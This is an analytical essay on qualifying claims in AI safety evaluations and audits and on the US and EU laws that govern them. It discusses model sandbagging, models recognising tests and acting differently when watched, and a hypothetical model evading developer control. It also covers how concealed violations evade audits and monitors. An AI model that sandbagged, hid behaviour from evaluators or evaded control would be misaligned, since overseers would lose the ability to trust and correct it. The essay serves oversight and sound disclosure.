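A single label can hide differences between results and how narrowly a model crossed a threshold. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, an older model, rated its persuasion risk "medium". The model had "marginally" crossed from low to medium in the text tests and remained low in the voice tests.

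A qualification in a technical report can also get lost in the announcement. When OpenAI announces that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, readers need to know the number of cases and the system card's caution about real use. OpenAI set a better example for public claims when it admitted that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra, because it named the kind of violation and the weakness of the check.

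Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, makes a broader criticism of 2025 reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He mainly objects that the companies listed results without explaining why those results implied safety. For example, OpenAI concluded that its o3 model had not reached the high-risk threshold for biological threats, even though the company's models matched or substantially outperformed the expert baseline on three of its four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its conclusion.

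He also argues that the companies' choice of methods hid how capable their models were. Google DeepMind first gave a model one attempt at a set of AI research tasks and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. Either figure could be correct for its own conditions, but a reader who saw only the first would have thought the model much less capable.

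Some readers defended the companies. One argued that Anthropic's demanding thresholds were reasonable because real work often requires long-term memory or continuous learning, and the tests did not. A model could therefore beat an expert on a test and still be of little help to an attacker. This may be why the companies reached their conclusions, but it doesn't answer the criticism that they failed to give a reason, and the same reader agreed that Anthropic should have explained its reasoning. Another reader asked who gets to decide what counts as a good evaluation.

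Stein-Perlman's evidence is from 2025, and some later reports are more candid, but the problem remains. In May 2026, METR found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Developers could fix much of this problem with little effort by stating, before each test, which result would change their minds. It would also help if evaluators said what kind of claim a test supports, as OpenAI itself recommends.

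### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It begins with a main claim, divides it into premises and gives evidence for each. Samadi describes the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as moving toward safety cases. In that version, Anthropic admits that it cannot specify in advance exactly which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which protections will then be enough, and commits instead to making a strong argument for safety. Its risk reports are supposed to cover the threats, the model's abilities, the protections and how well they work, and the remaining risk.

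An argument can be weaker than any of its premises. Suppose a developer's case for releasing a model requires all of the following to be true:

1. The test tasks represent the danger.
2. The evaluators tried as hard as a real attacker would.
3. The model did not underperform on purpose.
4. The safeguards stop most misuse.
5. The monitors catch most of what gets past the safeguards.

If five premises each have a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all five are true is 77% if they are independent, and could be as low as 75% if they are not. To guarantee 95% for the whole argument, however the premises are related, the developer would need 99% for each. A report can therefore express high confidence in every premise and still leave a one-in-four chance that the argument fails. If the argument fails, the developer has not shown that the model is safe, though it might be.

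These numbers can also give a false impression of precision. Nobody has a good way to put a probability on the third premise for a highly capable model. Mastrandrea and colleagues offer a partial solution for findings that depend on other findings, which is to assess each separately. A developer might write:

> If the model was trying to succeed, it very probably cannot complete this task. We have high confidence in that conclusion but low confidence that the model was trying to succeed.

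This is more useful than averaging high and low into "moderate confidence", because readers can see which premise to question and researchers can see what to study next. ODNI similarly asks analysts to state each assumption their argument depends on, explain what would follow if it were wrong, and name any signs that would change their judgement. For the third premise, such a sign might be a sharp rise in the model's score after training on a few correct answers.

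### The parts of a well-qualified claim

A public claim about detection needs eight pieces of information. If one is missing, readers tend to fill the gap with an assumption that favours the person making the claim.

| Part of the claim | What readers may wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|
| The rule | The check covered every danger |
| The kind and size of violation | The check catches small violations as well as large ones |
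| The detection probability and its basis | Someone measured it, or it is close to 100% |
| The effort at evasion | The figure holds against a violator who is hiding |
| The delay | An alarm would come early enough to stop the violation |
| What the auditor did not check | She checked everything |
| Who did the checking | The auditor was free to report a bad result |
| The expiry date | The claim still holds after the chips, models or methods change |

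In the claim "our audits would detect any prohibited training run", the word "any" covers runs of every size, at every site, by operators of every skill level. The claim also implies a detection probability of 100%, which no finite number of tests can establish. It leaves out when detection would happen and how the speaker knows.

A better version might read as follows. All the numbers and arrangements in it are illustrative.

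> From January to June 2027, we looked for unreported training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP at 11 of the country's 12 declared data centres and found none. To measure how often we would miss such a run, a separate team secretly added the records of 80 training runs to the data we reviewed. Sixty were undisguised, and we detected 54 of them within 60 days of their start (90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 96%). The other 20 imitated permitted work, and we detected 11 (55%, with an interval of 32% to 77%). We also wrongly flagged 5 of 100 compliant records. We did not test what would happen if an operator tampered with our meters. We had no access to the twelfth site, and we did not look for undeclared sites or for runs divided between sites. The regulator chose and paid us, and the operators could not block this report. The detection figures expire on 30 June 2028, or as soon as a site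 installs a new type of chip.

This statement is longer and less impressive, but a reader can use it to update her own estimate. If she initially puts the probability of an unreported run at the 11 sites at 10%, then with the 5% false alarm rate, a clean result lowers it to about 1.2% if the violator uses no disguise and to 5% if he imitates permitted work. If she thinks tampering is likely, she can see from the statement that the audit's protection against it has not been measured.

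The auditor should also disclose that her figures come from a test in which her colleagues added records to the data instead of running real training jobs. The test therefore measured how well she analyses data but not how well her sensors collect it. Her colleagues avoided real jobs because of the cost, since one run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 10,000 chips for about 29 days at the working rate assumed earlier. A few short training jobs would cost less and could test the sensors separately.

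Journalists and politicians will shorten any statement of this length, so the auditor should write the short version herself:

> We found no unreported large training run at the 11 sites we checked. Our checks catch about nine in ten undisguised runs and about half of disguised ones. We did not search for secret sites.

This version omits the intervals, the delay and the expiry date but keeps the facts most likely to change a reader's mind. A headline such as "audit confirms no illegal training" would contradict the full report and, in some countries, could be unlawfully misleading. An assurance level, such as AAL-1, could quickly show how much the auditor relied on the company's word, but it would not replace the detection probability.

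### Whether to publish miss rates

The public needs miss rates to interpret clean results, but a violator could use them to choose the way to cheat that is least likely to be detected. The argument for publishing miss rates has four premises.

1. Readers cannot interpret a clean result without the detection probability. This is true as a matter of arithmetic, as the previous example shows.
2. Most readers cannot get the figure in any other way. This is true of the public and most legislators, though a rival state might make its own estimate.
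3. Auditors who have to publish the figure will measure it more often and more carefully. This is plausible, since an auditor with no measurement would have to admit it, but it remains untested for AI.
4. These benefits outweigh the help that publication gives to violators. This is the premise that opponents dispute.

The argument against publishing also has four premises.

1. Violators can choose between methods of concealment. This is true of most organised violators, but not of an employee who breaks a rule by accident.
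2. They do not already know which methods work. This is doubtful for a capable state, because researchers openly publish tests of power meters, satellite images and monitors against various kinds of disguise. It is more plausible for a small group, or for the private checks of a single company.
3. The published figure would direct them to a better method. This depends on how detailed the figure is.
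4. The auditor cannot repair the weakness soon. If she can, she only needs to delay publication until she has done so.

The third premise against publication matters most in practice. Suppose a violator has three ways to hide a training run, and an audit detects them with probabilities of 90%, 60% and 15%. If he chooses at random, his chance of being caught is 55%. If the auditor publishes the detection probability for each method, he will choose the third, and his chance of being caught will drop to 15%.

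Publishing only the 55% average would keep the best concealment method secret, but it would mislead the public about the chance of catching a violator who had found that method independently. The auditor could instead publish the lowest figure without naming the method: "our detection probability is at least 15% for every kind of concealment we tested". Readers would have a figure that doesn't depend on the violator's ignorance. A violator would learn that a good method exists but would still have to find it.

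Publishing an honest low figure could encourage violations that silence would have deterred, because a violator who believes he has a 15% chance of being caught needs a much larger penalty to deter him than one who believes the chance is 55%. But deterrence that depends on a false belief fails against violators who have tested that belief, and meanwhile a government may take risks because it trusts the audit. When violations could cause severe harm, that is a strong reason to publish the low figure and improve the audit.

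Graded disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of detail, can reduce the conflict.

| Reader | What the auditor discloses |
|---|---|
| The public | All eight parts of the claim, with the lowest detection probability for each broad kind and size of violation |
| The regulator or the members of a treaty | The detection probability for each method of concealment, and the plan for repairing weak checks |
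| The auditor's team and a separate team that tests its checks | The raw records and the exact methods of the tests |

Nuclear inspectors already work in a similar way. The IAEA's board receives a full report on safeguards each year, and the public receives a shorter statement with some background. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna (2026) asked for the statement for 2025, its background and a summary to be made public. The June 2026 report on Iran was at first for official use only, but the board released it six days later.

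Keeping too much from the public also has drawbacks. Baute regrets that the IAEA's methods and results in Iraq remained largely unknown in the late 1990s. By 2002, he writes, many policymakers were more inclined to believe alarming claims on television than dull technical reports to the Security Council. The IAEA had submitted those reports, so the problem was partly a lack of publicity. An auditor who wants her findings to influence a decision has to explain them to people who will never read the technical annex.

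Graded disclosure can still reveal secrets. War on the Rocks warns that even a series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images, power use and hiring records. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. The article proposes letting inspected parties verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, but says it is unproven that this could work against a hostile state. An auditor can reduce the risk by pooling results from several sites and publishing them once or twice a year, although readers would then learn about problems later.

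A developer could also use the confidential levels to hide embarrassing results. In the 2026 pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, the company received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. To guard against such hiding, someone the developer cannot dismiss should confirm that the public figures agree with the confidential ones. The auditor should also have to publish each withheld weakness once the developer has repaired it, or by a fixed deadline unless the regulator grants an extension. Without a deadline, a developer could keep a weakness secret by never repairing it.

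With those safeguards, a reasonable default is to publish the lowest measured detection probability and withhold the method behind it. This gives most readers what they need and gives violators little they can act on. The default should change for a check that depends on a single trick that any violator could avoid after learning of it. The auditor might disclose that check only to the regulator and leave it out of the evidence for her public claim.

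## Legal duties that apply to claims about detection

A developer that publishes a clean result may have three legal duties. It must not mislead people about the risk, it may have to disclose how it tested the model, and it may have to let an outsider check whether it follows the rules. Different laws impose these duties, so a developer could file every required document and still break the law by misleading the public in its launch announcement. Signing the voluntary White House accord adds none of these duties.

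| Law | Main duty for claims about detection | Start | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not to mislead about catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of risk tests | January 2026 | State attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | January 2027 | State attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Not to deceive in commerce | Long established | Federal Trade Commission, often through orders that bind one company |
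| EU AI Act | To evaluate the riskiest models and document how | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | European Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | To undergo a yearly outside audit | January 2028 for audits | State attorney general |

### Misleading statements under California and New York law

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids them to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic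 risks, and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A misleading claim about how often a model cheats on coding tasks would probably fall outside the ban, unless the cheating was relevant to one of these dangers.

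The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was also reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer sincerely claims that its monitor catches 95% of violations but has never tested it, the claim might be made in good faith without being reasonable. The developer would have a much better defence if it had tested the monitor on planted violations and published the result with its interval, even if the monitor later missed something serious. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that lawmakers added this exception by amendment and also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

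The remaining penalty is small, since one million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalties section mentions only large ones.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish, before or when it releases a new model, summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require developers to disclose the number of trials, the token budget, the detection probability or any sign that the model recognised the test. It encourages but does not require them to match industry best practice. A developer could therefore probably comply with a short paragraph that names the risks it tested, reports that none passed its threshold and mentions one outside evaluator.

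Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so they do not help the public interpret a developer's claims.

The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's ban and its good-faith exception almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and the amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text requires slightly more in the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. As in California, only the attorney general can enforce the ban, and the law creates no right for private citizens to sue.

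The amendment changed the ban on misleading claims in a way that matters for clean results. According to the National Law Review, the earlier version forbade developers to knowingly make false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents produced under the law. The version now in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* does not mention omissions. It is broader in other respects, because it no longer requires the developer to have known that the statement was misleading. It also covers statements outside those documents, so a misleading launch post could breach it.

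Whether a developer is covered depends on a claim about compute. Both laws count the operations in the original training run and in any later training of the same model. SB 53 does not provide for an audit of that total, so the state may have to rely on the developer's own figure. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

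### The FTC's cases against Evolv and Workado

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive claims about any product. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their decisions. Leaving out an important fact can be deceptive too. The FTC also expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. It has applied these principles to two companies that sold detection products.

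Evolv makes scanners meant to detect weapons on people entering schools and other buildings. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) summarises allegations that Evolv claimed its system could detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items, and do both better than metal detectors. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* reports that in 2022 a scanner at a school failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which someone later used in a stabbing. Officials then made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

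One missed knife shows that the scanner did not detect all weapons, but it does not reveal the miss rate. The second figure shows that trying to lower that rate can cause many false alarms. If half of all harmless entries set off an alarm, staff at a school with 1,000 pupils would have to stop about 500 of them each morning. Evolv's scanner might have met the company's claim about detecting weapons at one setting and its claim about ignoring harmless items at another, but customers needed both at once.

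Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) covers claims about detection, false alarm rates, test results and comparisons with metal detectors, including claims implied through a product name or picture. Evolv may make such a claim only if it is not misleading and Evolv already has "competent and reliable evidence" that it is true. Qualified people must have produced and judged that evidence objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate.

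The evidence must also be sufficient in light of everything else that is reliably known. Evolv therefore cannot cite one favourable test and ignore three unfavourable ones. The order sets no minimum detection probability, so Evolv could sell a scanner that catches 60% of knives if it described the scanner honestly and had good evidence for the figure. The order imposes no fine, but some schools that bought scanners between April 2022 and June 2023 received the right to cancel their contracts.

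In 2025 the FTC brought a similar case against Workado, which advertised its tool for recognising AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, the model behind the tool had been trained to work well only on academic writing, and independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Guessing would be 50% accurate on a test in which half the texts are AI-written.

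Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-written, and the tool is equally accurate on both kinds. At 98% accuracy, it would flag 98 AI-written essays and 18 human-written ones, so about 84% of the flagged essays would be AI-written. At 53% accuracy, it would flag 53 AI-written essays and 423 human-written ones, so about 11% of the flagged essays would be AI-written. The settlement requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for claims about its products' performance and to keep that evidence. Workado also had to notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance.

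### How far consumer law reaches AI laboratories

An AI laboratory that tested its monitor on one kind of misuse and then advertised a 99% catch rate would be making much the same mistake as Workado by presenting a result from one kind of case as if it applied to all. Safety can also influence which model a business or consumer buys, so a misleading claim about it could meet the FTC's test.

The two settlements have less force against other companies than a court judgment would, because each order binds only the company that agreed to it and no judge had to decide whether the FTC's allegations were correct. But they suggest that the agency's approach does not depend on which party is in power. The FTC filed the Evolv case in the last months of the Biden administration, and Ferguson supported it in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He became the agency's chairman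 under President Trump, and the FTC pursued Workado during his chairmanship.

The law is harder to apply to system cards, which AI developers write partly for regulators and researchers, than to the claims Evolv and Workado made to customers. A developer could argue that a statement in a technical report or a policy debate is not marketing, although this argument would be weaker if the company repeated the statement in a launch post that also invited people to subscribe. The FTC also generally has no authority over true non-profits, so it might be unable to act on a misleading statement by a non-profit evaluator.

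The standard of evidence in the Evolv order would also be hard to apply to some AI claims. Testers can try real knives on a weapon scanner, but researchers have no generally accepted method of testing for covert sandbagging that gives accurate and reliable results. On a strict reading, a developer could not lawfully tell customers that its model never sandbags, because nobody can produce the required evidence. That would be reasonable, and the developer could still describe its tests and their results.

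It is less clear how these duties apply to comparisons between models. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its predecessor and had some evidence, including fewer serious flags on replayed coding tasks. If the FTC examined such a claim, the dispute would probably be about whether evidence from particular tasks can support a general statement about alignment.

The FTC may soon clarify its position. On 30 September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories, and Axios reported that the investigation had been under way for weeks. The investigation does not mean that any company broke the law, or that the FTC would treat a system card as it treated Evolv's advertising.

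### What EU law requires developers to test and document

The EU AI Act goes further than the American laws in regulating how developers test their models. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Their technical documentation must describe the evaluation criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations.

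The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's chapter on safety and security contains several commitments that bear directly on clean results:

- **Rigour.** Evaluations should measure what they are meant to measure, carry over to conditions outside the test, and be reproducible.
- **Elicitation.** Evaluators should try at least as hard as realistic misusers would. They should also reduce the risk that the model deceives them, for which the code gives sandbagging as an example.
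- **Uncertainty.** Developers should leave a safety margin that allows for errors in their assessments, such as weak elicitation.
- **Outside evaluators.** Qualified independent evaluators should test the model as well, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched properly and found nobody suitable.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Breaking a commitment in the code is therefore evidence, but not proof, of a breach of the Act.

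Most of this disclosure goes to the regulator. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model, but they have to publish only a summary, and only as far as the public needs it to assess or reduce systemic risks. This resembles graded disclosure, although the code does not require developers to publish a detection probability.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

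### Outside audits in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. During the year in between, Illinois will require large developers to publish their frameworks and test summaries, but not to have an auditor examine them.

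The developer chooses and hires the auditor, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must be competent and independent, and that their pay may not depend on the result. This removes the most obvious reason to approve a bad developer, though an auditor who wants next year's contract may still have a reason to be lenient. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) says the Illinois bill also sets rules for the auditor's access to information, keeping records and publishing the results.

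Morrison Foerster calls these "safety audits", while Levi and colleagues and Latham & Watkins describe audits of compliance, which is a weaker claim than safety. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to running 20 trials for each dangerous behaviour, and runs all 20. An auditor could correctly find that the developer complied, even though 20 trials would usually miss a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time. A clean compliance audit therefore supports a claim about safety only to the extent that the framework requires good tests.

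Another bill before the New York State Senate would add a similar duty to the RAISE Act. It would require large developers to hire a "third party verifier" every year to check whether they comply with their own frameworks. The bill defines the term to exclude the developer's affiliates.

California has so far concentrated on the auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside assessments. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Under SB 813, the state will designate independent verification organisations for their expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. The bill gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on their selection and regulation, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must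 also convene working groups on standards, and each designated organisation must report annually to the agency and the Legislature.

The digest describes no duty for developers to hire one of these organisations. An early version of SB 813 would have given them a strong incentive to do so. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. A certificate based on a weak test could then have protected a developer from claims by people harmed by what the test missed. The digest of the final law does not mention this presumption.

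California can still use SB 813 to improve claims about detection. The working groups could recommend, for example, that verification organisations test their methods on planted violations and publish how many they miss. The digest does not require this, so the value of a state designation will depend on the standards the agency adopts.

### A clean result that leaves out test recognition

Suppose a large developer runs 299 trials to see whether a new model will try to evade the developer's control. The model never does, but in 149 trials it writes that it is probably being tested. The developer announces, "In 299 trials, our model never tried to evade our control." The announcement is true but omits what the model wrote in those 149 trials.

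The missing fact would change how a careful reader interprets the result. Taken at face value, 299 clean trials put the upper limit on the model's rate of evasion at about 1%. If only the 150 trials in which the model did not write that it was being tested were informative, the limit would be about 2%, and it would be higher still if the model recognised some of those tests without saying so. Apollo Research declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence partly for this reason. That would help a regulator argue that the omission was material.

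**California and New York.** The developer's statement concerns a catastrophic risk, because the legal definition of that term includes evading control. The statement is not false, so the attorney general would have to show that it was misleading, a word SB 53 does not define. In ordinary usage, a true statement can mislead by leaving out a fact that changes its meaning, and a court could well read the law this way. The developer would reply that it reported a test result and made no promise about real use.

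New York's law forbids misleading statements, and an omission can make a statement misleading. The developer could point out that lawmakers removed the word "omissions" from the ban. But they replaced the whole law with one modelled on California's, so the change may show only that they wanted the two states' rules to match. The ban would be harder to apply to a developer that published nothing about the test.

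The omission might also breach the duty to publish a summary of the results, but neither law specifies how complete a summary has to be. If the developer had removed the awareness figure from a required document as confidential, it would have had to describe and justify the redaction. It is less clear what happens if the developer never included the figure.

In a consumer law case, the FTC would have the advantage that its policy expressly covers omissions. The hard part would be showing that the announcement was likely to mislead customers about something that affected their decisions. The Evolv order does not bind this developer, but it indicates what the FTC might demand in a settlement. The order's requirement to consider all the relevant evidence would count against the developer, because its own transcripts contained the reason for doubt.

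In the EU, a developer that had signed the Code of Practice would have promised to reduce the risk of deception during evaluations and to account for uncertainty in its safety margin. If its report to the AI Office also left out the awareness, the Commission could reasonably question whether it had kept those promises. If the Commission formally asked for the evaluation results and the developer withheld the figure, the developer could be fined for supplying incomplete information. The case would be weaker if the developer told the AI Office everything and omitted the figure only from its public announcement.

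From 2028, an Illinois auditor might discover the omission by reading the transcripts. Whether she had to report it would depend on the Act's requirements and on what the developer committed to in its framework. If the developer had committed to reporting test recognition, the omission would be a clear breach in California and New York as well, since both states require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. That requirement gives cautious developers a reason to commit to less in their frameworks.

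Small changes to the facts could decide the case.

| Change in the facts | Likely effect on the developer's position |
|---|---|
| It adds "so the model will not evade control in use" | Much weaker, because this conclusion depends on the missing fact |
| An outside evaluator had warned it about test recognition | Weaker, because the omission is harder to defend as reasonable |
| It never looked for signs of recognition | Good faith is more plausible, but competent evaluators now routinely look |
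| It reports the awareness in the system card but not in the announcement | Stronger, although the FTC might object if most customers saw only the announcement |

Recognising a test is probably not a reportable incident by itself. California and New York both require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days after discovery, and New York allows 72 hours. The rule excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and this exclusion might cover the trials in this example. It might not cover a model that deliberately hid its knowledge of biological weapons in an ordinary knowledge test. Even then, lawyers could disagree about whether fooling a test amounts to getting around a developer's controls.

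A regulator might never learn about the omission unless an employee reported it. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer broke the law and report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An outside evaluator might not have the same protection.

The developer could avoid most of these legal questions by adding one sentence to its announcement: "In 149 of the 299 trials, the model wrote that it was probably being tested, so these results may not show how it behaves in ordinary use."
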